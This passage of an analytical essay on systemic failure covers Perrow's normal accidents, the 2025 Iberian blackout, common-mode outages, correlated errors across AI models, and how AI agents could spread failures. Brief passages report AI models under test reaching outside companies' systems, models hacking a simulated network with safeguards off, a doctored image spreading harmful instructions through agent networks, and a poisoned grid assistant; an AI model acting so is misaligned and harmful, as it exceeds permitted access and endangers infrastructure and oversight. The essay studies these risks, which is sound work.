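Time pressure of this kind comes from tight coupling, one of the two properties that Charles Perrow thought made serious accidents inevitable. The other is complexity, by which he meant that parts can affect one another in ways that neither designers nor operators expect. He added that the two properties call for opposite kinds of management. Operators of a complex system need freedom to investigate odd events and improvise, while a tightly coupled system needs strict central rules because there is no time to improvise. An organisation that runs a system with both properties, such as a nuclear power station, cannot fully satisfy either need.

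Perrow also warned that safety devices can make matters worse, since each one adds complexity. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) gives examples from the history of American nuclear weapons. In the 1960s the US Air Force kept an armed bomber circling near its missile-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so that the crew could report whether a sudden loss of contact meant an attack. In January 1968 one of these bombers crashed a few miles from the base. If its weapons had exploded and destroyed the radar, commanders might have mistaken the accident for an attack.

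Perrow's best-known opponents were a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts. In the 1980s they began to study organisations that did dangerous work with very few serious accidents, among them the US Navy's aircraft carriers and the American air traffic control system. They found that a carrier's crew followed rank and written procedure in quiet periods. When aircraft were landing every minute or so, authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem at hand, and even the most junior sailor on deck could halt a landing that looked unsafe. Perrow considered this combination impossible, but constant training and deliberate duplication of checks made it work.

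This reply is weak because a crew that can halt a landing still has some slack. *Beyond Normal Accidents* calls Perrow too pessimistic, but it is just as critical of his opponents on this point. It argues that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling, for instance by keeping aircraft far apart. If so, the organisations that the Berkeley group admired mostly avoided Perrow's problem rather than solving it.

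The evidence from both sides is limited because each started with cases that suited its conclusion. Perrow began with a famous accident, and the Berkeley group with organisations known for avoiding accidents. Perrow also never said how often his inevitable accidents should occur. An inevitable accident may still be so rare that the technology is worth having. Keith Bell, an electrical engineer quoted in UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), says that major power failures, affecting large regions or whole countries, happen once or twice a year worldwide. He adds that grid operators mostly succeed in keeping their systems stable, so both camps could cite the record in their favour.

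### The Iberian blackout of 2025

On 28 April 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power, leaving nearly 60 million people without electricity. It was the worst blackout in Europe for more than 20 years. Investigators have since published an unusually detailed account of how it spread and how it stopped. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of experts, led by two people from countries that the blackout did not affect. The main events, from ENTSO-E (2025) and the slides that accompany ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), were:

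| Local time in Spain | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:21 | Power and frequency swing back and forth in two episodes, and operators calm them |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer in Granada disconnects, removing 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants in Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, removing 928 megawatts |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
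| 12:33:21 | Protective devices cut the alternating-current lines to France |
| 12:33:24 | The Spanish and Portuguese grids collapse completely |
| 12:44 | The first line from France is live again |
| 00:22 the next day | Portugal's transmission grid is fully restored |
| about 04:00 | Spain's transmission grid is fully restored |

The collapse took 27 seconds from the first disconnection. It was the first blackout in Europe caused by a cascade of excessive voltage. High voltage can damage equipment, so generators disconnect automatically when it goes above a set level. Many generators also help hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which is energy that moves back and forth through the lines without doing useful work. Each generator that disconnected stopped absorbing it, so the voltage rose further and triggered more disconnections, as Power Magazine explains.

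The blackout combined two of the mechanisms. As in an overload, fewer and fewer generators were left to hold down the voltage, and each had its own threshold for disconnecting. The failure then spread beyond the power grid through dependency. According to Euronews (2026), the blackout cut telephone and internet connections, stopped trains and closed businesses.

Many conditions had to coincide. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main lines, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little room below the level at which generators disconnect. Its wind and solar plants did not adjust their reactive power when the voltage changed, because the rules did not require them to. Some conventional power stations did less than expected to help control the voltage. Spain also had reactors, large coils that pull the voltage down, but staff had to switch them on by hand. At 12:32, only about 58% of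 their capacity was connected, and there was no time to add the rest.

Some generators should not have disconnected when they did. The main grid was at 417.9 kilovolts when the Granada transformer disconnected, well within the Spanish limit, according to *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025), which presents the panel's earlier findings. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) reports that at least ten disconnections broke the technical requirements, and that the panel could not find the cause of most of the early disconnections. Investigators had trouble getting good data from several Spanish companies, so the remaining gaps may never be filled.

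Much of this resembles the accidents Perrow described. To calm the swings in power earlier that half-hour, the Spanish and French operators followed an agreed procedure, connecting extra lines and reducing the flow of power to France. The swings stopped, but lightly loaded lines raise the voltage, so a measure meant to make the grid safer also brought it closer to dangerously high voltage. Automatic defences also failed because they cut off some customers to correct a shortage of power, which does not fix excessive voltage.

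But the blackout may have been avoidable. UKERC, a British energy research centre, considers that the conditions that day were challenging but should have been manageable. Spain's grid operator had already recognised that wind and solar plants ought to help control the voltage, and was waiting for the regulator to approve new rules. The expert panel recommends measures that are already technically feasible. Approving the rules sooner might have prevented this blackout, but it would not have removed the wider problem Perrow described, because operators can only write rules for dangers they have recognised.

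### Why the blackout stopped at the border

The rest of Europe had no significant disturbance, apart from a small area of France near the Spanish border that was briefly affected. This was because devices on the lines between Spain and France disconnected them automatically once the two sides had fallen out of step. The decision had to be made within about two seconds, too quickly for a person. T&D World credits these devices with stopping the loss of synchronism from spreading further into the European grid.

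The links affected Spain's neighbours differently. Portugal had lost no generators up to 12:33:18, but it was closely tied to Spain and collapsed with it. France was also linked to Spain, but it escaped because the other links disconnected automatically, and in time, when the grids lost synchronism. A direct-current line between France and Spain had no such automatic response. Operators had set it to carry a fixed amount of power, so it kept exporting electricity to France until the final second, even though Spain was short of power.

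Links then helped Spain to recover. Most power stations need electricity to start, so a grid that has lost all its power has to begin with the few that can start alone, or draw power from a neighbouring grid. In Spain, the first line from France was live 11 minutes after the collapse and a line from Morocco 20 minutes after that, and several hydroelectric plants started by themselves. Portugal had only two power stations that could start alone. Both failed at first and started only at 16:11 and 17:26. Reconnecting to Spain at 18:36 then sped up Portugal's recovery.

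According to ENTSO-E's times, restoring the transmission grid took just under 12 hours in Portugal and about 15 and a half in Spain. Other accounts range from up to 10 hours (Euronews) to about 17 hours for the last customers (UKERC). The figures probably measure different things, since the main lines can be working before every street has power, and many homes had power again long before the whole grid was restored.

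The blackout is therefore mixed evidence for premise 4. A fault in one province blacked out two countries faster than anyone could react, then disrupted other systems that were working properly. But it stopped at a border where engineers had installed equipment to stop it, and nearly all the lost service was back within a day. The pessimist needs more than this to show that connected systems cannot contain their own faults.

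The recovery may have owed something to luck. In *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*, González (2026) reports the regulator's warning that nobody has ever fully tested the procedure for restoring the grid. The regulator also wants the operator to supervise more closely the power stations responsible for restarting it. Spain could import power from France and Morocco only because their grids were still running. If a flaw in shared equipment had brought down all three grids together, no neighbour could have helped.

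## Failures that strike many systems at once through a shared component

In a common-mode failure, many systems fail together because they share a component, a supplier or a flaw. Unlike a cascade, the failure does not have to spread from one system to another, so cutting the links between them does not help. For example, if a flaw in shared control software had shut down French and Spanish power stations at the same moment, cutting the lines at the border would not have protected France.

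*Systemic Cyber Risk*, a Carnegie Endowment primer (Forscey, Bateman and colleagues, 2022), draws the same distinction under other names. It calls a cascade a "chain reaction" and the failure of many identical copies "contagion", although such a failure need not pass between victims. One of its examples is Log4j, a small logging program inside millions and perhaps billions of devices. In November 2021 researchers disclosed a flaw in it that could give an attacker complete control of a machine. The volunteers who maintained Log4j took two weeks to release a patch and then had to release two more. Many organisations struggled to apply the patches because Log4j was hidden beneath layers of other software. Meanwhile, an attacker could target any vulnerable machine directly, without first breaking into its neighbours.

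### Why backups disappoint

Suppose a hospital has two computer systems, either of which can run its wards, and each is down on 1% of days. If they fail independently, both are down on 0.01% of days, or about once in 27 years. Now suppose a tenth of each system's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a bad update to software they share. This cause disables both systems on 0.1% of days, and separate failures coincide on roughly another 0.008%. The hospital now loses both systems on about 0.11% of days, or about once every two and a half years, which is about eleven times as often as if they failed independently.

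Buying a third system of the same kind would hardly help. If failures were independent, it would cut the chance of losing every system to one in a million, but the shared cause disables the third system too, so the chance stays at 0.1%. The hospital would gain more by keeping two systems and halving the share of failures with a common cause, which would cut the chance to about 0.06%.

Systems can also fail together without sharing any part, because some situations are hard for all of them. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives the standard formula for two systems, A and B:

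chance that both fail = (A's failure rate × B's failure rate) + covariance

The covariance is positive when A and B tend to have trouble with the same situations. Suppose one situation in 20 is hard, and each system fails in a fifth of the hard ones and in none of the others. Each system then fails 1% of the time, but both fail in 0.2% of situations, 20 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

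In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of one missile-defence program, and each version was run on the same million test cases. More than one version failed in 1,255 of those cases, far more than would be expected if the failures were independent. People with similar training had made mistakes on the same hard parts of the problem. Ghanem reports that two groups repeated the experiment in 2026 with AI coding agents and again found substantial common-mode failure.

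Ghanem is mainly worried about companies that use one family of AI models both to write software and to check it. A model that tends to write a certain flaw may also tend to overlook it. To test for this, he proposes planting flaws from other sources in some code and comparing how often the checker misses those with how often it misses the writing model's own. If it misses 10% of the planted flaws and 40% of the writing model's, the ratio is 4, whereas an independent checker's ratio would be 1. He also suggests that writing, defending and attacking software all fail together, but presents this as a hypothesis because nobody has yet measured all three.

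### Three large outages

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. On 19 July 2024 it sent its customers a data file containing an error that its checks had missed. The software tried to read a value that wasn't there, which crashed Windows, and many machines crashed again every time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million computers had failed.

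The affected computers were less than 1% of the world's Windows machines, but they included some at airlines, banks and hospitals. An article in Just Security gives an estimate of $5.4 billion for direct losses at Fortune 500 companies and reports that airlines had trouble for over a week. Technicians often had to repair the computers one at a time. CrowdStrike said about 97% were working again six days later.

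Each computer received the patch from CrowdStrike, not from another computer, though the article also says the patch "replicated itself globally", as a worm would. An airline's computers would still have crashed if it had cut every connection to other airlines. Cutting its connection to CrowdStrike would have prevented the crash, but would also have stopped the updates that protect its computers from new attacks.

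The outage at Amazon Web Services on 20 October 2025 was a cascade within Amazon and a common-mode failure for its customers, most of whom had no links to one another. Amazon rents computing to other companies, and for safety it ran several copies of a program that maintains the internet addresses of its database service. In its Virginia region, one copy fell behind and restored an old set of addresses. Another copy then deleted that set as out of date, which left the service with no address. Snapchat, Roblox, the messaging service Signal and several British banks were among the many services that stopped or faltered. Engineers put the address back in less than three hours, but by then the fault had spread to the systems that start new virtual computers and distribute traffic, and full recovery took about 15 hours.

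Less than a month later, a database change at Cloudflare doubled the size of a file that the company sends to its servers every few minutes. The file exceeded a limit built into the servers' software, which crashed and disrupted ChatGPT and the social network X, among others. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours. Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* cites industry estimates of $5 billion to $15 billion for a November 2025 outage at a major technology provider, almost certainly this one. That seems high, since the outage lasted only a few hours, nobody had to repair customers' machines, and many of the lost sales were probably only delayed. The estimates are also hard to compare with the CrowdStrike figure, which covers only the largest American companies.

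None of the three failures required an attacker, and in all of them an automatic process delivered or created the fault faster than people could check it. Using more suppliers doesn't always protect a customer, because those suppliers may rent from the same cloud provider. According to Just Security, Microsoft, Amazon and Google hold about two thirds of the world market for cloud services.

These outages support premise 4 more directly than the blackout does, since no border device could have stopped them. Their effects were also temporary, such as a few days of cancelled flights and a few hours without Snapchat. Forscey and colleagues, writing before all three, judged that no cyber event had come close to the harm of the 2008 financial crisis or Covid-19, and these outages do not change that judgement.

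### Many firms, one algorithm

An AI model can also cause a common-mode failure while running normally, by giving everyone the same bad answer. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, studied the simplest case, in which two firms each hire one person. Each firm can rank the applicants using its own assessor or an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking, whereas the assessors make independent mistakes. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available.

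Suppose two firms each hire one of three applicants, who are worth 2, 1 and 0 to whichever firm hires them. Each firm has its own assessor, who ranks the best applicant first 57% of the time. In one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, the firms then hire people worth 2.483 in total, on average. An algorithm that ranks the best applicant first 60% of the time is the better choice for each firm, whatever the other does, so both adopt it, and the average total falls to 2.472. If the algorithm badly underrates the best applicant, both firms miss her, whereas a second assessor would have given her another chance.

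Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that in this ranking model there is always some level of accuracy at which a better algorithm has this effect. But the loss in the example is less than 0.5%, and it disappears once the algorithm picks the best applicant more than about 61% of the time. Their own examples include a loss of about 4% with two firms and one of about 0.2% with three. The loss can be larger under other assumptions, and in another standard ranking model sharing the algorithm makes no difference. The result matters mainly because the loss can occur without anything breaking. A loss this small and steady would be very hard to notice.

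### Different models, similar mistakes

A firm might hope to avoid all this by choosing a different model from its competitors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, checked how different the models really are. They took the answers to multiple-choice questions that two public leaderboards had collected, and looked only at cases where both models in a pair were wrong:

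| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Pairs giving the same wrong answer | If they guessed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more than others. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. So as firms switch to better models, they may become more likely to make the same mistakes.

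Comparing models' agreement on wrong answers with random guessing overstates how closely their errors are linked, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would attract independent models too. Faulty questions can also inflate the count of shared errors, since models that give the same correct answer are all marked wrong when the official answer is mistaken. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models got wrong, and traced some of the agreement to errors in the test.

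Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real CVs. When 20 firms each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants, about a fifth of applicants got no interview anywhere. With random rankings, the share would have been about 0.3%. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, and competent recruiters would have rejected them too, so only part of the difference is due to shared mistakes.

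Shared errors weaken the common safeguard of asking several models and taking the majority answer. If 15 independent models were each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, the majority would be right 99.6% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote among 15 models was right on only 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average and often outvoted those that were right.

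A panel of models can be chosen to reduce shared errors. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) gave 38 models the same 100 open-ended prompts. They measured how similar in structure two models' replies were by how much better the replies compressed together than separately. After they corrected for length and for which characters the replies used, pairs with less similar replies shared fewer wrong answers on all ten sets of test questions, though the relationship was modest. Panels of five chosen for this kind of diversity gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable panels, a useful improvement but far smaller than independent errors would give.

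### What insurers fear

An insurer's worst losses depend on whether its customers' failures coincide. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a given year. It expects to pay $10 million a year, and if the claims are independent, it will almost never pay more than $25 million. If a tenth of each customer's risk comes from a single cause that affects them all at once, the insurer still expects to pay $10 million a year, but in one year out of 1,000, on average, every customer claims and it owes $1 billion.

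In November 2026, Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published a report on this problem, *The AI Resilience Challenge*. According to *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026), the researchers interviewed 36 Zurich executives and 14 outside specialists between July and September. The report distinguishes concentration, where many firms rely on one provider or model, from correlation, where separate systems fail in similar ways because they have similar data, design or decision rules. Concentration causes an outage that everyone notices, while correlation may come to light only later, when unconnected firms receive similar complaints or lawsuits.

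The report sorts AI risks into four zones by how well people understand them and how far losses could spread. The first contains limited losses that ordinary insurance can in principle cover, and the second contains losses with a known cause that could hit many companies at once. In the third, errors are hard to understand and liability is unclear. In the fourth, nobody can predict much about the cause or the scale. A risk can move from one zone to another as firms adopt more AI or get better at recovering from its failures.

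The University of St.Gallen's *AI Resilience* (2026), which announced the report, warns that failures could spread across entire industries. The report does not estimate how likely this is. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) points out that the report does not measure how often such failures happen or what they cost. Nearly three quarters of the interviewees worked for one insurer, Zurich, so the interviews are better evidence of what concerns Zurich's staff than of how AI systems fail.

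The report suggests watching for rising premiums, lower limits on cover and new exclusions as early signs that a risk is becoming unmanageable. By that standard there was little alarm in August 2026, when Reuters, according to Cueto, found that insurers including QBE and Beazley were mostly clarifying how existing policies apply to AI rather than adding exclusions.

### What diversity costs

Having many different components is expensive, and it can make each of them worse. A company that supplies half the world can employ hundreds of security specialists, while one that supplies a few dozen firms may have two. If 100 firms share a product that has a 1% chance of failing each year, an average of one firm a year is affected. If they instead use ten smaller products, each with ten users and a 3% chance of failing each year, the average is three. Sharing therefore does a third as much harm on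 average, provided that harm is proportional to the number of firms affected.

The answer changes if simultaneous failures are worse than the same failures spread out. When one hospital's computers stop, other hospitals can take its patients, but not if all their computers stop too. If the harm grows with the square of the number of firms that fail together, the ten smaller products do only about 30% as much harm on average as the shared one, even though they fail more often.

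The benefit of diversity also depends on what a firm wants to protect. A firm with two different systems can keep working as long as one of them does. But if both hold its customers' records, a thief needs to break into only one. If each system independently has a 1% chance of failing, using two instead of one lowers the firm's chance of losing service from 1% to 0.01% but raises its chance of having the records stolen from 1% to almost 2%.

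Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, defend shared algorithms in hiring, although Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 paper on their dangers. Critics fear that someone rejected by a shared algorithm will find no job anywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if 90 firms each hire one of 100 applicants, ten people will be left without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when all decisions come from a single ranking. They accept that several algorithms together contain more information than one of the same quality, but argue that somebody could combine them into one better algorithm, if this proves practical. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on how much a hiring market can lose in a model of this kind, and concludes that the danger to overall welfare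 does not seem grave.

In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, firms hired the best people when each used a company's latest model. Those models shared more errors than randomly selected models did, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity. Applicants who found jobs were also more likely to get one they wanted when all firms used the same model.

This defence does not apply to outages. In a hiring market with a fixed number of jobs, when an error denies one applicant a job, another applicant gets it. But when a faulty update stops one airline's computers, no other airline gains a working computer, and if the update stops every airline's computers, the total loss is the sum of their losses.

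The best argument for a shared component in that setting is that its supplier can repair it everywhere at once, as browser makers did when they turned on post-quantum encryption. The same channel can spread a fault just as widely, but a supplier can reduce this risk by sending each update to a small share of users first. CrowdStrike adopted this practice after its outage for the type of file that had caused it.

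Sharing a component is therefore better when failures are mild, attackers are a bigger worry than outages, and the supplier can repair every copy remotely. Diversity is worth its drawbacks when people could not cope with losing every copy at once, or when someone has to visit each machine to fix it, provided that the alternatives fail at different times. Log4j had the drawbacks of sharing without its main advantage, because the same flaw was everywhere and nobody could repair all the copies. A popular open-weight AI model would be in the same position, since its developer cannot update other people's copies.

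## What AI agents change, and what a global catastrophe would require

A component such as Log4j does nothing until a program calls it. An AI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps with little human direction) can run programs, send messages and place orders. This may make premise 4, that a technology's faults do not stay local, more plausible for agents than for older software. People who think so usually argue that agents act too fast for anyone to step in and create links nobody has mapped, and that AI and the infrastructure it runs on increasingly depend on each other.

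### Failures at machine speed

Researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, reviewed 226 sources and described four ways AI could spread a failure from one piece of infrastructure to another (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026, *SoK*). It can link equipment that engineers had kept apart, for example when a mistaken demand forecast changes which power stations run. It can give many operators the same corrupted model. AI systems that protect equipment can amplify a disturbance if they keep reacting to one another. Finally, AI can do all this before anyone has time to investigate.

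The Iberian grid collapsed in 27 seconds and the ChainDrop worm began copying itself within three minutes, and neither needed an AI agent. Thapa and colleagues therefore make AI sound more novel than it is when they contrast it with physical infrastructure, where they say failures spread over hours.

Agents matter because they can take over decisions that people used to make and remove the delay. Suppose a price list has a misplaced decimal point, each firm in a long supply chain adjusts its prices to match its supplier's, and someone corrects the error after an hour. If a clerk at each firm takes a day to change the prices, the error never gets past the first firm, but if an agent does it in ten seconds, the error can pass through 360 firms.

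A firm can require a person to approve every action, but this helps only if the person has time to think. An agent that proposes an action every ten seconds makes 360 proposals an hour. A supervisor who needs two minutes to check each one can examine 30, and must delay the other 330 or approve them unread. Thapa and colleagues call this the speed-oversight gap. They want operators to measure the time from the start of unsafe behaviour until somebody contains it, including the time spent checking the alert and deciding what to do. By that measure, a detector that raises the alarm in a second may be little better than one that takes a minute.

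Speed can also help contain a failure. The devices that protected France from the Iberian blackout worked because they did not need a person to trigger them. Whether faster automation makes failures worse depends on what people automate, and they can keep a delay where they want one.

The review has little evidence about how often AI spreads failures between systems. Of its sources, 157 cover the new abilities AI gives attackers and defenders, but only 23 cover propagation across systems. Thapa and colleagues say the evidence on propagation is sparse partly because such cascades are hard to observe. They add that their counts reflect what researchers have published, not how often incidents occur.

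### Links that nobody mapped

The review's main example is an invented grid company whose AI assistant draws on manuals, incident tickets and notes on the grid's layout. An attacker tampers with one of these sources. During a difficult shift, the assistant recommends a switching action that looks routine but is unsafe, and a tired operator accepts it. This puts more strain on neighbouring parts of the grid, while other software reuses the false information and slows the recovery. A map of the company's power lines and cables would not show that a document could affect a switch.

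Some unmapped links already exist because employees use AI tools without telling their employers, a practice Thapa and colleagues call "shadow AI". An engineer who pastes a fault report into a public chatbot creates a dependency that appears in no inventory, and may also disclose how the plant works.

Agents could add many more links. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) expect networks of agents to be faster than networks of people, and larger because software is easy to copy. They also expect them to be denser, because a general-purpose agent can deal with many kinds of partner. Twenty specialised programs connected in a ring have 20 links. Twenty agents that could each call any of the others would have 190 possible links, and the ones in use could change from minute to minute.

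In Watts's model, adding links made sparse networks more dangerous but dense ones safer. An operator who doesn't know which links exist can't tell which kind of network it has. Hammond and colleagues also think that agents may come to prefer dealing with other AI systems, which answer quickly and cheaply. A service could then become a hub without anyone planning it, and its owner might not protect it as one.

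Still, links between agents can be easier to trace than links between people. A company can record every call its own agents make, which it could never do for conversations between its staff. These records help less when an agent calls another company's agent, which then calls a third company's.

### What passes between agents

Links are dangerous only if something harmful travels along them. Hammond and colleagues tested whether ordinary errors build up as AI systems pass on information. They had GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, repeatedly rewrite each of 100 news articles in different styles, such as for teenagers. After each rewrite, they asked the model ten factual questions about the original article. It answered about 96% correctly at the start and under 60% by the eighth rewrite, losing roughly 6% of the remaining correct answers each time.

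Changing an article's style tends to remove some detail, and GPT-3.5 is far weaker than current models, so the exact figures are weak evidence about agents today. But the experiment shows why testing one agent at a time is inadequate, because a reviewer who compared each version only with the one before it would have found eight fairly small changes.

A malicious message can spread much faster than an honest mistake. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 simulation of up to a million AI agents, in which a single doctored image could spread harmful instructions to the whole network through routine exchanges. The number of rounds this took grew only with the logarithm of the number of agents. For example, if the number of affected agents doubles each round, starting from one agent, 20 rounds are enough to reach a million, and one more reaches two million. Real agents run on a variety of models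 and have different safeguards, so a message that works on one may fail on the next. If it fails often enough, R falls below 1 and the spread stops, as with a disease.

Agents can also cause harm together when none of them has made a mistake. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, a study from the Fraunhofer FOKUS institute in Berlin, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) look for risks that nobody could deduce from a single agent's behaviour. One of their scenarios is herd behaviour among trading agents in an electricity market. If 100,000 households each had an agent that charged a 5-kilowatt battery when power was cheap, and all the agents responded to the same price in the same second, demand would jump by 500 megawatts, more than the 355 megawatts of generation whose loss began the Iberian collapse.

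Darius and colleagues describe research on these risks as only beginning, and they study the risks by constructing scenarios. A scenario can show that a harm is possible and suggest where to look for it, but not how likely it is. A grid company could prevent the battery surge, for instance, by having each agent wait a random number of minutes.

### AI and the power grid

The third argument has better evidence, though mostly in one direction. Data centres need electricity, network connections and often water for cooling. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) cites a McKinsey forecast that global data-centre power demand will rise from about 60 gigawatts in 2023 to between 171 and 219 gigawatts in 2030. AI could account for around 70% of data-centre capacity by then.

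On 22 July 2026, data centres in northern Virginia that were drawing nearly 4,000 megawatts suddenly disconnected from the grid and switched to backup generators. According to PJM (2026), which runs the grid there and in neighbouring states, this was the third such event in two years. Howland (2026) reported in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* that it was also the largest in PJM's history.

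A sudden drop in demand can be as dangerous for a grid as the loss of power stations. The excess generation pushes up frequency and voltage, and other equipment may disconnect, as it did in Spain. In Virginia, operators brought frequency and voltage under control, and the grid suffered no lasting harm. Each data centre had protected its own computers, but so many reacted in the same way that they put the grid at risk. David Souder, who runs PJM's system operations, called this way of operating "unsustainable".

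*AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) cites at least 26 similar incidents in Texas between 2023 and 2025 in which large computing sites disconnected during routine voltage disturbances. AI is only part of the cause, because data centres do much besides AI and some of the sites that worry grid operators mine cryptocurrency.

AI training does create an unusual difficulty for power grids, however. Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Barrier to Bridge* that grids have always relied on customers' demands being largely independent. Suppose a million homes use one kilowatt each on average, and each home's use typically varies by one kilowatt. If they vary independently, most of the changes cancel out, and the total of 1,000 megawatts typically varies by only about one megawatt. In a large training centre, thousands of chips work on a single job and start and pause together,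 so their changes in demand add up. Bashir and colleagues write that one such site can draw as much power as a mid-sized city, with swings of hundreds of megawatts in seconds.

Regulators were already working on the problem. Six days before the Virginia event, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (Patel, 2026) reported that the US energy regulator had ordered mandatory standards for data centres and other large computing sites. According to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026), PJM proposed in September that such sites must stay connected through ordinary disturbances, and in November PJM and the body that writes North America's grid standards sent the regulator separate proposals. Engineers know how to make data centres ride out a brief change in voltage. Adjusting the ones already in use is harder, and PJM wants to do it through a transition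 plan.

There is much less evidence that grids depend on AI. Grid companies use it to forecast demand and plan maintenance, but the loss of an AI service did not cause the Iberian blackout. The worry is that grid companies will come to need AI during a crisis. If a blackout outlasted the fuel for the data centres' generators, and the grid company needed software in those data centres to restart the grid, neither the grid nor the data centres could restart without the other. The company could avoid this by keeping its restart tools on its own computers, with its own emergency power.

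Zheng and Yang (2026) write in *Resilience Enhancement of Electricity-Computing Interdependency System against Contingency* that people largely underestimate this mutual dependence, both in normal operation and during recovery. They modelled a power shortage in which other infrastructure needed the data centres' computing. Adjusting the data centres' share of electricity as conditions changed increased the whole system's resilience by more than 20%. This result comes from one model, but it suggests that cutting off data centres first in a shortage could be a mistake if hospitals or repair crews rely on them.

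### The path from a local fault to a global catastrophe

Each of these mechanisms could make an outage larger, but a large outage is still far from a global catastrophe. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) write that a catastrophe would require a local fault to spread, its effects to hinder the response, people to lose the ability to organise, and recovery to fail. They insist that evidence for one step is not evidence for the rest, and they do not estimate how likely the whole sequence is.

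**The initiating event.** Local failures will occur. They can begin with a malfunction, a careless decision or deliberate misuse. CrowdStrike's faulty file involved neither AI nor an attacker. In July 2026, AI models being tested reached the systems of outside companies, and OpenAI has acknowledged that the AI company Hugging Face was one of those affected.

AI models are also becoming more capable of causing such an event. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, according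 to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A defended company would be harder to break into.

Companies can test updates and limit what each agent may do. This can prevent many initiating events but not all of them, so the later steps matter more. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a small fault in a critical service can do more harm than a large one in an isolated component.

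**Propagation.** There is strong evidence that failures spread between systems within a region. The Iberian blackout stopped trains and cut telephone connections, and the 2011 Japanese earthquake reduced sales at firms far from the damage. The evidence that failures could spread worldwide is much weaker, because the effects in Japan faded with distance and the blackout stopped at the French border. A flaw in software used everywhere could avoid both limits because it would already be present in every country.

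Spare equipment, alternative suppliers and automatic disconnection can stop a failure from spreading, but only if they keep working in the conditions that caused it. A second supplier, for example, doesn't help if it uses the same faulty software as the first.

**Feedback.** An outage becomes harder to end when its effects delay the repairs. Suppose engineers would normally need ten hours to restore power, but every hour without power adds half an hour to the job, because telephones fail and crews cannot buy fuel. If g is the extra repair time that each hour of outage causes, then

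length of outage = normal repair time / (1 − g)

With g at 0.5, the outage lasts 20 hours. At 0.9 it lasts 100 hours, and at 1 or above it never ends without outside help. As with R in an epidemic, g only has to stay below 1 for people to regain control.

In Spain and Portugal it evidently did, since both transmission grids were working again within 16 hours even though the blackout had disrupted telephones and the internet. Repair crews can keep g low by having their own radios, fuel and printed instructions. AI could raise g if crews relied on an assistant that was offline, or lower it by helping them find faults sooner.

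**Loss of coordination.** A country may have engineers, spare parts and food but be unable to get them where they are needed. Sienicki and Sienicki think this could happen if communications failed, if people no longer trusted official instructions, or if institutions fought over who was in charge. Their account is mostly conceptual, and no large-scale AI failure has yet tested it. Thapa and colleagues point out that after an AI failure, it may be unclear whether the operator or the model's supplier is responsible, and that response plans written specifically for AI are still limited.

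Rehearsals, clear legal authority and a means of communication that does not rely on the failed system would help. Coordination is unlikely to disappear everywhere. A town may still be able to run its own water supply and clinic when the national government can do little.

**Failure of recovery.** Even a catastrophe that affected all of civilisation might not be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three permanent outcomes: human extinction, the loss of any prospect of a viable civilisation, and the loss of meaningful human influence over the future. If Q is the chance of avoiding all three after a catastrophe, then

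chance of a permanent outcome = chance of catastrophe × (1 − Q) + chance of a permanent outcome without a catastrophe

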